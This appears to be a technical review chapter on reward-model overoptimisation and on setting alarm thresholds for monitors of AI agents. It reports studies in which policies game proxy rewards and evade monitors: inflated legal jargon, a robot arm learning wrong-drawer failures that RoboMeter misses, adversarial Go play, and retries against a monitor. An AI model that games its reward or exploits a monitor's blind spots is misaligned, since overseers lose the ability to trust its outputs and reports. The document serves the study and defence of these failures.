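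### How true reward rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels. The researchers then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

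They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so true reward fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

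With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. For simplicity, the proxy score in the table rises by 1 for each unit of d.

| d | Answers sampled (n) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4 | 0 |

An operator who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. The answers at d = 1 and d = 3 are equally good, but the proxy score is three times as high at d = 3, and it is highest where the gain in quality has fallen to zero. With the same a and b, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at d ≈ 20 and reach zero at d ≈ 55. The fitted values of a and b differ between methods, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL divergence, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it.

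Gao and colleagues distinguish several sources of error, and two of them matter most here. One is random noise in the scores. If the noise and the true reward follow independent bell curves, the real share of any apparent gain is

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

When the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. An operator could correct for this by rescaling the score, and true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Rescaling can't fix this, because the best and worst answers may both have high scores.

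Because the gold model was a learned network, the experiment left out the errors people make when they label answers. Gao and colleagues also considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

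### Newer models and more data

The pattern has survived four years of better models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. Their theory predicts that the attainable gain grows roughly as

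√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation adds nothing and risks doing harm.

Extra data therefore helps only slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. A curve of this shape fitted the experimental results well (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although log M without the square root fitted nearly as well in some experiments.

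Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research. Each model was trained on scores from a proxy, which was a copy of the same model, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. By then, Qwen3-8B had achieved 8% of the improvement available from training directly on the expert's scores, and Haiku had achieved 39%.

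Their results on how well the proxy agreed with the expert are more relevant to monitoring. After 350 steps of training on stories, the proxy generally agreed with the expert less than it had at the start, even when the researchers had just updated its prompt with new expert feedback. In later rounds its scores were also close to their maximum, so a threshold would do little to separate one story from another.

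A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose average proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of training. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% over the same steps, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

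### A failure that grows with success

A monitor can get worse even if true performance doesn't fall. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to raise the success probability from RoboMeter, the value model used as a failure detector in earlier tests. The task was to open the middle drawer of several. In some failures the arm opened the wrong drawer, and in most of the others it made little progress.

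| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMeter | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, 17.2% of runs succeeded and 14.1% opened the wrong drawer. RoboMeter's scores separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of 0.850, but they separated successes from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of only 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall AUROC was much higher because it averages over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is, and many failures were easy to tell from successes.

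Training changes those weights. Wrong-drawer runs made up 17% of failures before training and about 34% afterwards. Even if RoboMeter separated each kind of failure from success as well as before, this shift alone would lower its overall AUROC to about 0.78. An existing success test based on RoboMeter, with a threshold of 0.6, accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes in a related set of runs. Used as an alarm, it would flag successes more often than wrong-drawer failures.

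Luo and colleagues explain the growth with the rule that an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer runs mostly replaced runs that had achieved nothing, so they could become more common even though successes scored at least as well. The researchers tested the rule on a second task, stacking a cube with decoys present, by predicting which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Training raised the rate of this error from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had predicted and did not raise it in the other two.

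The effect carried over to a real robot arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, and the policies trained on RoboMeter did so in 24.2%. Luo and colleagues removed most of the increase by rescoring each run on images that showed the objects not named in the instruction back in their original places. This method needs no labels, but it works only where someone can re-render the scene and knows which kind of error to remove.

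Liu, Xu and colleagues also warn that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test may not match its performance in use. The useful test of a monitor is how often it detects each kind of failure that the finished policy produces.

### Inputs found by search

Someone outside the system can also search for inputs that a score misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet lost to human amateurs. The opponent won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

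KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning would have made a very poor alarm. The estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones. The resignation rule in KataGo's test matches requires five turns below 5%, so it would have triggered only after the ring was lost.

The opponent was rewarded for winning, not for fooling KataGo's value estimate. But KataGo's moves and value estimate come from the same network and the same training games, so the misunderstanding that caused its blunder also made the estimate miss it. The opponent's own value estimate, which was trained on games against KataGo, changed more slowly and was less confident. A monitor with different training can therefore detect a danger that the system's own critic misses.

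More search helped only partly, and KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Keeping the network secret isn't a full defence either, because one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

Language-model scores can be vulnerable to similar searches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an automatic search over prompts in which one change raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model copy the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

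### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an output that one model scores too high should not get too high a score from all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds for fine-tuning, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

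With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers, using the mean score, the lowest score or a disagreement penalty raised final performance by about 30% over a single reward model. When a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately flipped, the gain reached about 75%. The lowest score and the disagreement penalty prevented over-optimisation in both settings, but the mean didn't prevent it with the flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced performance.

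Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real preference data. They compared ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task with best-of-n, summaries chosen by a single reward model won, on average, 85.3% of comparisons with the original policy's summaries, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining.

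Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared errors. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. Training for better summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. All five reward models favoured these changes, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement between the models. The same can happen with ensembles of critics.

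Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding members helps so little. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation ρ, the ensemble is worth

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5, and no number of such judges is worth more than 1.7. In their own tests, four judges were worth about 1.5.

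The paper also proves that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge overrates confident answers by one point. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were one point better, so distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence of quality. On 120 mathematics questions with 32 candidate answers each, an ensemble of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. No scheme for weighting the judges' scores clearly beat the plain mean.

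### Weights set by labelled examples

A small set of correct labels can show which scores deserve trust. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several scores sᵢ into a weighted sum and choose among sampled answers with probabilities based on

exp(Σ ωᵢ sᵢ(x, y))

The name stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". The scores can come from reward models or from the log-probabilities that language models assign to an answer. The weights ωᵢ are those that give the best results on 200 examples with known correct answers, and they can be negative.

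One test used multiple-choice science questions and an artificial reward model that favoured a wrong answer at a chosen rate. The language model alone was right 63.4% of the time. As the reward model got worse, its weight shrank, and accuracy fell back only to about the language model's level. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, its weight became negative, so its preference for an answer counted against that answer, and accuracy rose again.

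In a second test, the team pooled four language models' probabilities to choose among candidate answers to school mathematics problems. Pooling usually led to better choices than using any one model's probabilities or their plain sum, but it added little when the strongest of the four models had written the candidates.

SLOP gives each score one weight for all inputs, so it can correct a score that is unreliable everywhere but not one that is right about most failures and wrong about a particular kind. RoboMeter would have kept a high weight on the drawer task for that reason. The artificial reward model also made errors at a fixed rate, so the test doesn't show how well the weights would work after a policy had been trained to raise the combined score.

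### Retraining on new outputs

Developers can also collect labels on the policy's latest outputs and use them to update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final true reward. Going from one round to two therefore raises the true reward as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, also describes diminishing returns from repeated retraining.

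The method used to update the proxy matters a lot. Ye and Benton tried rewriting its grading instructions and, separately, fine-tuning it on the expert's full written assessments.

| Policy | Update to the proxy | Share of available improvement | Reduction in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | New instructions or examples | up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | about 80% | up to 20-fold |
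| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 100% | 3-fold |
| Haiku 4.5 | New instructions or examples | up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10-fold |

New instructions helped mostly in the first round. For Haiku, the proxy with new instructions did no better than the original. A proxy fine-tuned only on the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit than one that learned from the written reasons.

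In the experiments with new instructions, Ye and Benton had the expert grade about 100 outputs after every 50 training steps, and stopped training when the grades clearly fell, because over-optimisation was difficult to reverse. They also tried sending the expert the outputs on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most. This improved the proxy no more than sending randomly selected outputs did, which is further evidence that a score's uncertainty is a poor guide to its exploitable errors.

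Retraining removes only the errors that the policy has already found. KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with the dangerous rings. A later network won all 50 games in one test against the original opponent. After Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games against that network playing at a superhuman setting. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the developers later added more such positions, and that another opponent beat the resulting network in 56% of games, even when the network used 65,536 steps of search per move.

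### A monitor that stays out of training

The remaining option is to monitor with a score that the policy has never been trained to raise. Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues show the benefit. They evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. The evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. Similarly, when one reward model picked the best of n answers, reward models that shared its pretraining overrated the chosen answers, while separately pretrained ones scored them much lower.

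Keeping a second copy of the reward model in reserve is therefore not enough. A monitor needs different training data, and preferably a different base model, to avoid the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Even then, it may share mistakes with the reward model if both learned from people who were fooled in the same way. Afrin and Shihab's result applies here too, so finding such mistakes requires an outside check, such as running the code or measuring where the drawer ended up.

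A monitor can also easily lose its independence. If developers use it to choose among ten training runs, they are applying best-of-n selection against it with n = 10. A deployed system can do the same by retrying whenever the monitor flags an answer. Suppose all of a policy's answers to a task are bad, and the monitor wrongly passes 10% of them. If the system makes up to ten independent attempts and delivers the first that passes, the user receives a bad answer 65% of the time. Limiting the number of retries lowers that figure, and sending the task to a person after the first alarm keeps it at 10%.

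## Turning a score into an alarm

The simplest rule for a monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score falls below a threshold λ. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, write it as

Φₜ = 1 if sₖ < λ for some step k ≤ t, and otherwise 0

where sₖ is the score after step k, and Φₜ = 1 means that the alarm has gone off by step t.

Each check gives a good run another chance to set off the alarm. If a single check wrongly flags 5% of good runs and the checks are independent, then n checks flag 1 − 0.95ⁿ of them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the results as 22.6% after 5 checks, 40.1% after 10 and 64.2% after 20. Scores at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, which lowers these figures, but the error rate of a single check isn't enough to calculate by how much. That rate alone is consistent with a total after 20 checks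 of anywhere from 5%, if every check flags the same good runs, to 100%, if each check flags different ones.

A run sets off the alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ, so the operator should treat the whole run as one observation and set λ using the lowest scores of good runs. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that do predictive maintenance, missed its false alarm target when its thresholds came from single time windows and met it when they came from whole trajectories.

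A well-calibrated score can still produce too many false alarms. If 30% of runs succeed and every run scores 0.3, an alarm that flags scores below 0.4 will flag every successful run. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) set the threshold equal to the intended false alarm rate. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a target of 40% produced false alarms on 60% of successful runs. Recalibrating the scores first did not reliably fix this.

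### Levels, drops and separate thresholds for each step

A fixed threshold treats all tasks alike. An alternative is to flag a run when its score falls a set amount below its starting score. Subtracting the starting score removes any constant that depends only on the prompt, and such constants make a fixed threshold on a reward-model score unreliable. It also avoids flagging a task merely because it is hard. But if scores can't go below 0, a run that starts at 0.2 can't drop by 0.3, so a rule that requires that drop never flags the most hopeless tasks. The rule also needs a starting score from before anything has gone wrong, but some runs go wrong at the first step. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step of 1,000 runs by tool-using agents, and on two of the four task sets, a large share of the first errors came at step 1.

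If the score Vₜ were the exact probability of success at step t, the size of the drop that triggers the alarm could be chosen without any labelled runs. Among runs that go on to succeed, the odds of failure, (1 − Vₜ)/Vₜ, do not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property reaches 1/α times its starting value in at most a fraction α of runs, however often anyone checks. An alarm that goes off when the odds of success fall to α times their starting value therefore flags at most a fraction α of successful runs.

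With α = 5%, a task that starts at 0.9 has odds of 9, so the alarm goes off at odds of 0.45, a probability of 0.31. A task that starts at 0.5 has odds of 1, so the alarm goes off at odds of 0.05, a probability of 0.048. Using the level of 0.31 for both tasks could flag up to 45% of the successful runs on the harder one. With a fixed level, most false alarms therefore occur on hard tasks, even if the score is perfect.

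Real critics are far from exact, so Sadhuka and colleagues learn a correction from labelled runs. At each step t, a classifier uses all the scores so far to predict the probability of success, gₜ. With π as the overall success rate, the test statistic is

Mₜ = [(1 − gₜ)/gₜ] × [π/(1 − π)]

Mₜ estimates how much more typical the scores are of failed runs than of successful ones. An alarm goes off when Mₜ crosses a threshold, so the raw score that triggers it can differ from step to step. On HotpotQA, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%, this test detected 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successful runs. A single threshold on each run's worst score detected only 36% of failures, but it also flagged only 12% of successful runs, which explains part of the gap in detection. The verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text. Such a model may use only a few distinct numbers,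 in which case no single threshold could get closer to 40%.

Rules that depend on the step can also end up measuring elapsed time, as the robot progress probe's score partly did. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found that elapsed time alone could flag every failure in one set of simulated robot tasks, with false alarms on 10.1% of good runs. When they counted only the time before each task's shortest recorded run ended, elapsed time had an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

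Another option is to accumulate evidence over many steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses cumulative sums, a classical method for detecting change. In its usual form, the method measures how unusual each reading is, subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. A long series of slightly odd readings can therefore trigger an alarm, while the effect of a single odd reading soon fades. The paper fits its alarms only on healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure.

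### Choosing the threshold

Schirmer and colleagues use the fixed level and choose λ from labelled runs. Let R̂(λ) be the share of n safe calibration runs whose lowest score is below λ, and let ε be the highest acceptable false alarm rate. Their first method, conformal risk control, picks the largest λ that satisfies

[n/(n + 1)] R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

If k of the n safe runs fall below λ, the left side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 100 safe runs and a target of 5%, four false alarms give 5/101 = 4.95%, but five give 6/101 = 5.94%, which exceeds the target. To allow only four, the operator sorts the lowest scores from each of the 100 runs and sets λ to the fifth from the bottom. If the bottom five are 0.12, 0.19, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.36, then λ = 0.36.

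The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next run. If that run is safe and comes from the same source as the other 100, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The run sets off a false alarm only if that score lands in one of the bottom five places, which has a probability of 5/101.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For the set the operator drew, the actual false alarm rate could be higher. With 100 safe runs and no tied scores, there is a 44% chance that the rate exceeds 5% and a 2% chance that it exceeds 10%.

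The second, stricter method computes an upper confidence bound U(λ, n, δ) that is at least the true rate with probability 1 − δ, then picks the largest λ for which U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε. Gao uses an exact version of this bound based on the ranking of scores. The table shows how many false alarms each method allows in the calibration data for a 5% target, with 95% confidence for the stricter method.

| Safe calibration runs | Conformal risk control | High-confidence bound |
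|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | No valid threshold |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 372 | 17 | 11 |

The stricter rule needs at least 59 safe runs, or at least 299 for a 1% target. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a slightly looser formula. At the same confidence, it would allow no false alarms among 100 runs.

Both methods can instead limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. The operator counts misses among labelled failures and picks the smallest λ that meets the target. The false alarm rate then depends on the score's quality. This version also requires labelled failures. At a 1% failure rate, collecting even the 19 failures that the averaged rule requires for a 5% target would take about 1,900 labelled runs.

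### Tests on mathematics and harmful content

Schirmer and colleagues monitored two language models on MATH, the set of competition mathematics problems used in earlier tests of critics. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored each step of each solution.

Both threshold methods kept false alarms within their guarantees. One version of the E-valuator test, whose guarantee assumes exact probabilities, exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's answers. Conformal risk control detected more wrong answers than the high-confidence threshold, which detected about as many as the version of E-valuator that sets its limit from labelled runs. The thresholds raised alarms about halfway through the solutions they flagged, much earlier than the E-valuator tests. But the delay is measured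 only on detected failures, so a monitor that misses the difficult cases can look faster than one that eventually catches them.

Running a process reward model takes extra compute, so the team also tried a signal that needs almost none. They scored each step of Mistral's solutions by the log-probability of its least likely token. At a false alarm rate near 30%, monitors using the process reward model detected more than 90% of wrong answers, while those using log-probabilities detected about 50%. Random flagging would detect about 30%. Many applications couldn't tolerate that many false alarms, even with the process reward model's higher detection rate.

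The tests on harmful content used safety classifiers as signals, so they support the method of setting thresholds but provide no evidence about reusing critics or reward models. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, where the signal came from a small model trained on that dataset to detect harm token by token. It stayed below 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, where the signal came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. False alarms stayed within the target in both tests, but that guarantee implies little about detection, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet it.

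### Process reward models as monitors

Some process reward models are value functions. They learn to predict the success rates of sampled continuations, which are the same estimates of V(s) that researchers have used to test critics. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of labelling and a related method that learns values directly from final results.

As with any value function, the estimate holds only for the model that wrote the continuations. The labelling rule matters as well. If a step counts as good when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, the target is 1 − (1 − V)⁸, which turns a 10% chance of success into a score of 0.57. Setting λ from the deployed policy's own runs allows for such differences in scale. (The Qwen model in the mathematics test isn't a pure value function, since its developers combined sampled continuations with a language model's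 judgement of each step.)

Sun and colleagues trained a process reward model without labelling steps individually. Each step gets the label of the solution's final answer, and the model can assign some probability to a "buffer" category when that label looks doubtful. The model flags the first step whose probability of being correct is below a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the share of correct solutions that passed fell gradually. The share of wrong solutions in which the model flagged the actual mistake rose, then fell sharply as it began flagging sound steps before the mistake. The best balance was at 0.9, well above the 0.5 that someone might choose by treating the score as a literal probability.

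Performance also depended heavily on problem difficulty. On school mathematics, the model located the first error in 63.8% of wrong solutions and wrongly flagged 11.4% of correct ones. On Omni-MATH, a much harder set, the figures were 27.7% and 27.4%. With an alarm for the whole run, a flag at any step of a wrong solution would be a detection, so the alarm would miss fewer failures than these figures suggest, but its false alarm rate would be the same.

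Steps taken by tool-using agents are harder to judge than steps in written mathematics because they can be reasonable and still achieve nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore labelled 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, counting a step as incorrect if it depended on an uncorrected mistake. They asked 20 language models to reproduce the labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with its reasoning mode on, matched 81.6% of the labels but identified the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. The two models whose errors were examined in detail rated too many steps as correct and had particular trouble with neutral ones. All the models were given the complete run, which a live monitor wouldn't have. Newer models would probably do better.

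A monitor that flagged every run containing an incorrect step would make a poor alarm, even if it judged every step correctly. In the customer-service tasks, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8% were incorrect, or about one per run. These errors cluster, so many successful runs have none, but in others the agent makes mistakes and then corrects them. Unlike a score for the correctness of each step, a score for the chance of eventual success can account for these recoveries.

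### When failures are rare

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, a monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs will flag 90 failures and 495 good runs, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take more than 300 safe calibration runs, with none scoring below the threshold. The score also has to separate failures from the lowest-scoring safe runs. AUROC barely measures this separation because it averages over all thresholds.

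Gao shows how large the difference can be, using probes that read a language model's internal activations. One probe predicted whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. That is too few cases to estimate the detection rate precisely, but enough to rule out a high rate.

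### New conditions and updated policies

The guarantees require calibration runs and deployment runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Otherwise, the next good run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A change in what good runs look like invalidates the guarantees, but a change in how often the system fails does not by itself, because the false alarm rate is calculated only from good runs. For example, if runs become twice as long and the checks are independent, a threshold set for 5% false alarms will produce 9.75%, even if every individual score is as accurate as before.

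In Gao's test on the hidden-instruction attacks, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% for the main probe and 20% for a combined monitor on new tasks. For the main probe, a gap this large would occur about 0.2% of the time if the old and new cases came from the same distribution. *ConfGuard*'s simulations also included deployment under conditions missing from its calibration data. The false alarm rate averaged 4%, below the 5% target, but reached 6.1% in one of the ten repetitions.

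Updating the policy can make the score unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Compressing the models to lower numerical precision reduced the probes' area under the curve by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Realigning the new model's activations with the old model's, which requires no labels, repaired all 111 of the damaged cases on which Duan tried it. A value estimate computed from the policy's activations could become unreliable in the same way. A critic that uses only the text would avoid this problem, but its estimates would still be for the old policy.

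Moving the threshold doesn't help if the score no longer ranks failures below successes. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms with four vision-language-action models. A monitor trained on one task had an average AUROC of 0.62 on that task, but only 0.536 after an unannounced switch to another task or policy version. Instead of leaving the monitor frozen, they retrain its last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded and keeping the monitor close to the original. This adaptive monitor had an AUROC of 0.656 after the switch, compared with 0.613 for a monitor retrained from scratch at the moment of the switch. In the first ten runs after a switch, it did no better than the frozen monitor, with both at 0.53, but by runs 21 to 30 it had reached 0.71. Before the switch, it was worse than the frozen monitor, at 0.56.

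Their threshold τ adapts separately. The monitor scores risk, so high values are bad, and τ moves only after a successful run:

τ ← τ + η(A − α)

A is 1 if the run set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a target α of 10% and a step size η of 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one successful run in ten sets off an alarm. In simulation, this kept false alarms between 8.2% and 8.9% overall, but they reached 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. In the set of tasks used to design the method, updating after failures as well cut false alarms to 0.5%, but detection fell from 94% to 29% because correct alarms also raised the threshold.

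Operators often don't know which runs succeeded, so they may instead adjust the threshold to keep the overall alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that such a threshold also adapts to real faults. If a fault permanently shifts the score by d, the monitor raises about d/η extra alarms in total, where η is the step size of the threshold adjustment. For a shift of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, that is about four extra alarms. The alarm rate then returns to its target, and the fault continues unnoticed.

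Some labels are therefore necessary, but not for every run. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with a language model's judgements to detect when a question-answering system's error rate has become too high. In one test, the alarm came about 220 steps after the error rate crossed the limit, compared with about 250 using human labels alone. For planned changes, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) recommends choosing the new model and threshold, calibrating them and certifying the result before each deployment. If every attempt at certification counts against a fixed error budget, a single guarantee on false alarms can cover a series of updates.

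### What each response demands of the score

An accurate alarm can still make a system worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. On HotpotQA, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most 4 percentage points.

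Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

so intervening helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain, and the full test found one of 2.8 points. Only about one pilot run in nine succeeded without intervention, so the estimate of d rests on very few runs.

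The condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of runs would fail without intervention, the monitor detects 90% of those failures with a 5% false-alarm rate, and intervening rescues half of the failures it detects. Intervening then reduces failures overall only if it causes fewer than one in eleven of the good runs it interrupts to fail.

Undoing an action also requires a score that shows which step was wrong. If the score changes several steps after the mistake, as tends to happen with language-model critics, going back one step leaves the mistake in place. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint instead, but this can't unsend an email.

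**Stopping the run** loses a good result whenever the alarm is false. When Sadhuka and colleagues stopped flagged runs on MATH, they used 84% of the original tokens, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%. They saved 16% of the tokens and lost 14% of the correct answers, which is hardly better than skipping 16% of the problems at random. On their most favourable dataset, the system kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Stopping makes more sense when continuing could cause harm, but then the score has to trigger the alarm before the harmful action. Stopping also prevents the operator from learning whether the run would have succeeded, so the operator needs to let some flagged runs continue where that is safe, as AlphaGo Zero did with a tenth of its games.

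**Escalating to a stronger model or a slower check** allows for more false alarms, since each one uses only time and compute. The first score must detect nearly all failures, because runs it doesn't flag never get the second check. If the second check also detects 90% of failures with 5% false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first score's, the 585 alarms in the earlier example shrink to about 106, of which 81 are real. If both scores were trained on the same preferences, their errors would not be independent, and the second check would help much less.

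If an alarm sends a run to a person for review, the operator can raise only as many alarms as reviewers can handle. If reviewers have time for 100 of the 585 flagged runs, they should see the 100 with the worst scores, so the ranking among flagged runs matters more than the exact probabilities. The alarm also has to come early enough for someone to read the run and act. The operator can use reviewers' verdicts as labels to recalibrate the monitor, but only if reviewers also check a random sample of the runs it passed. Otherwise, the operator never learns which failures the monitor misses.
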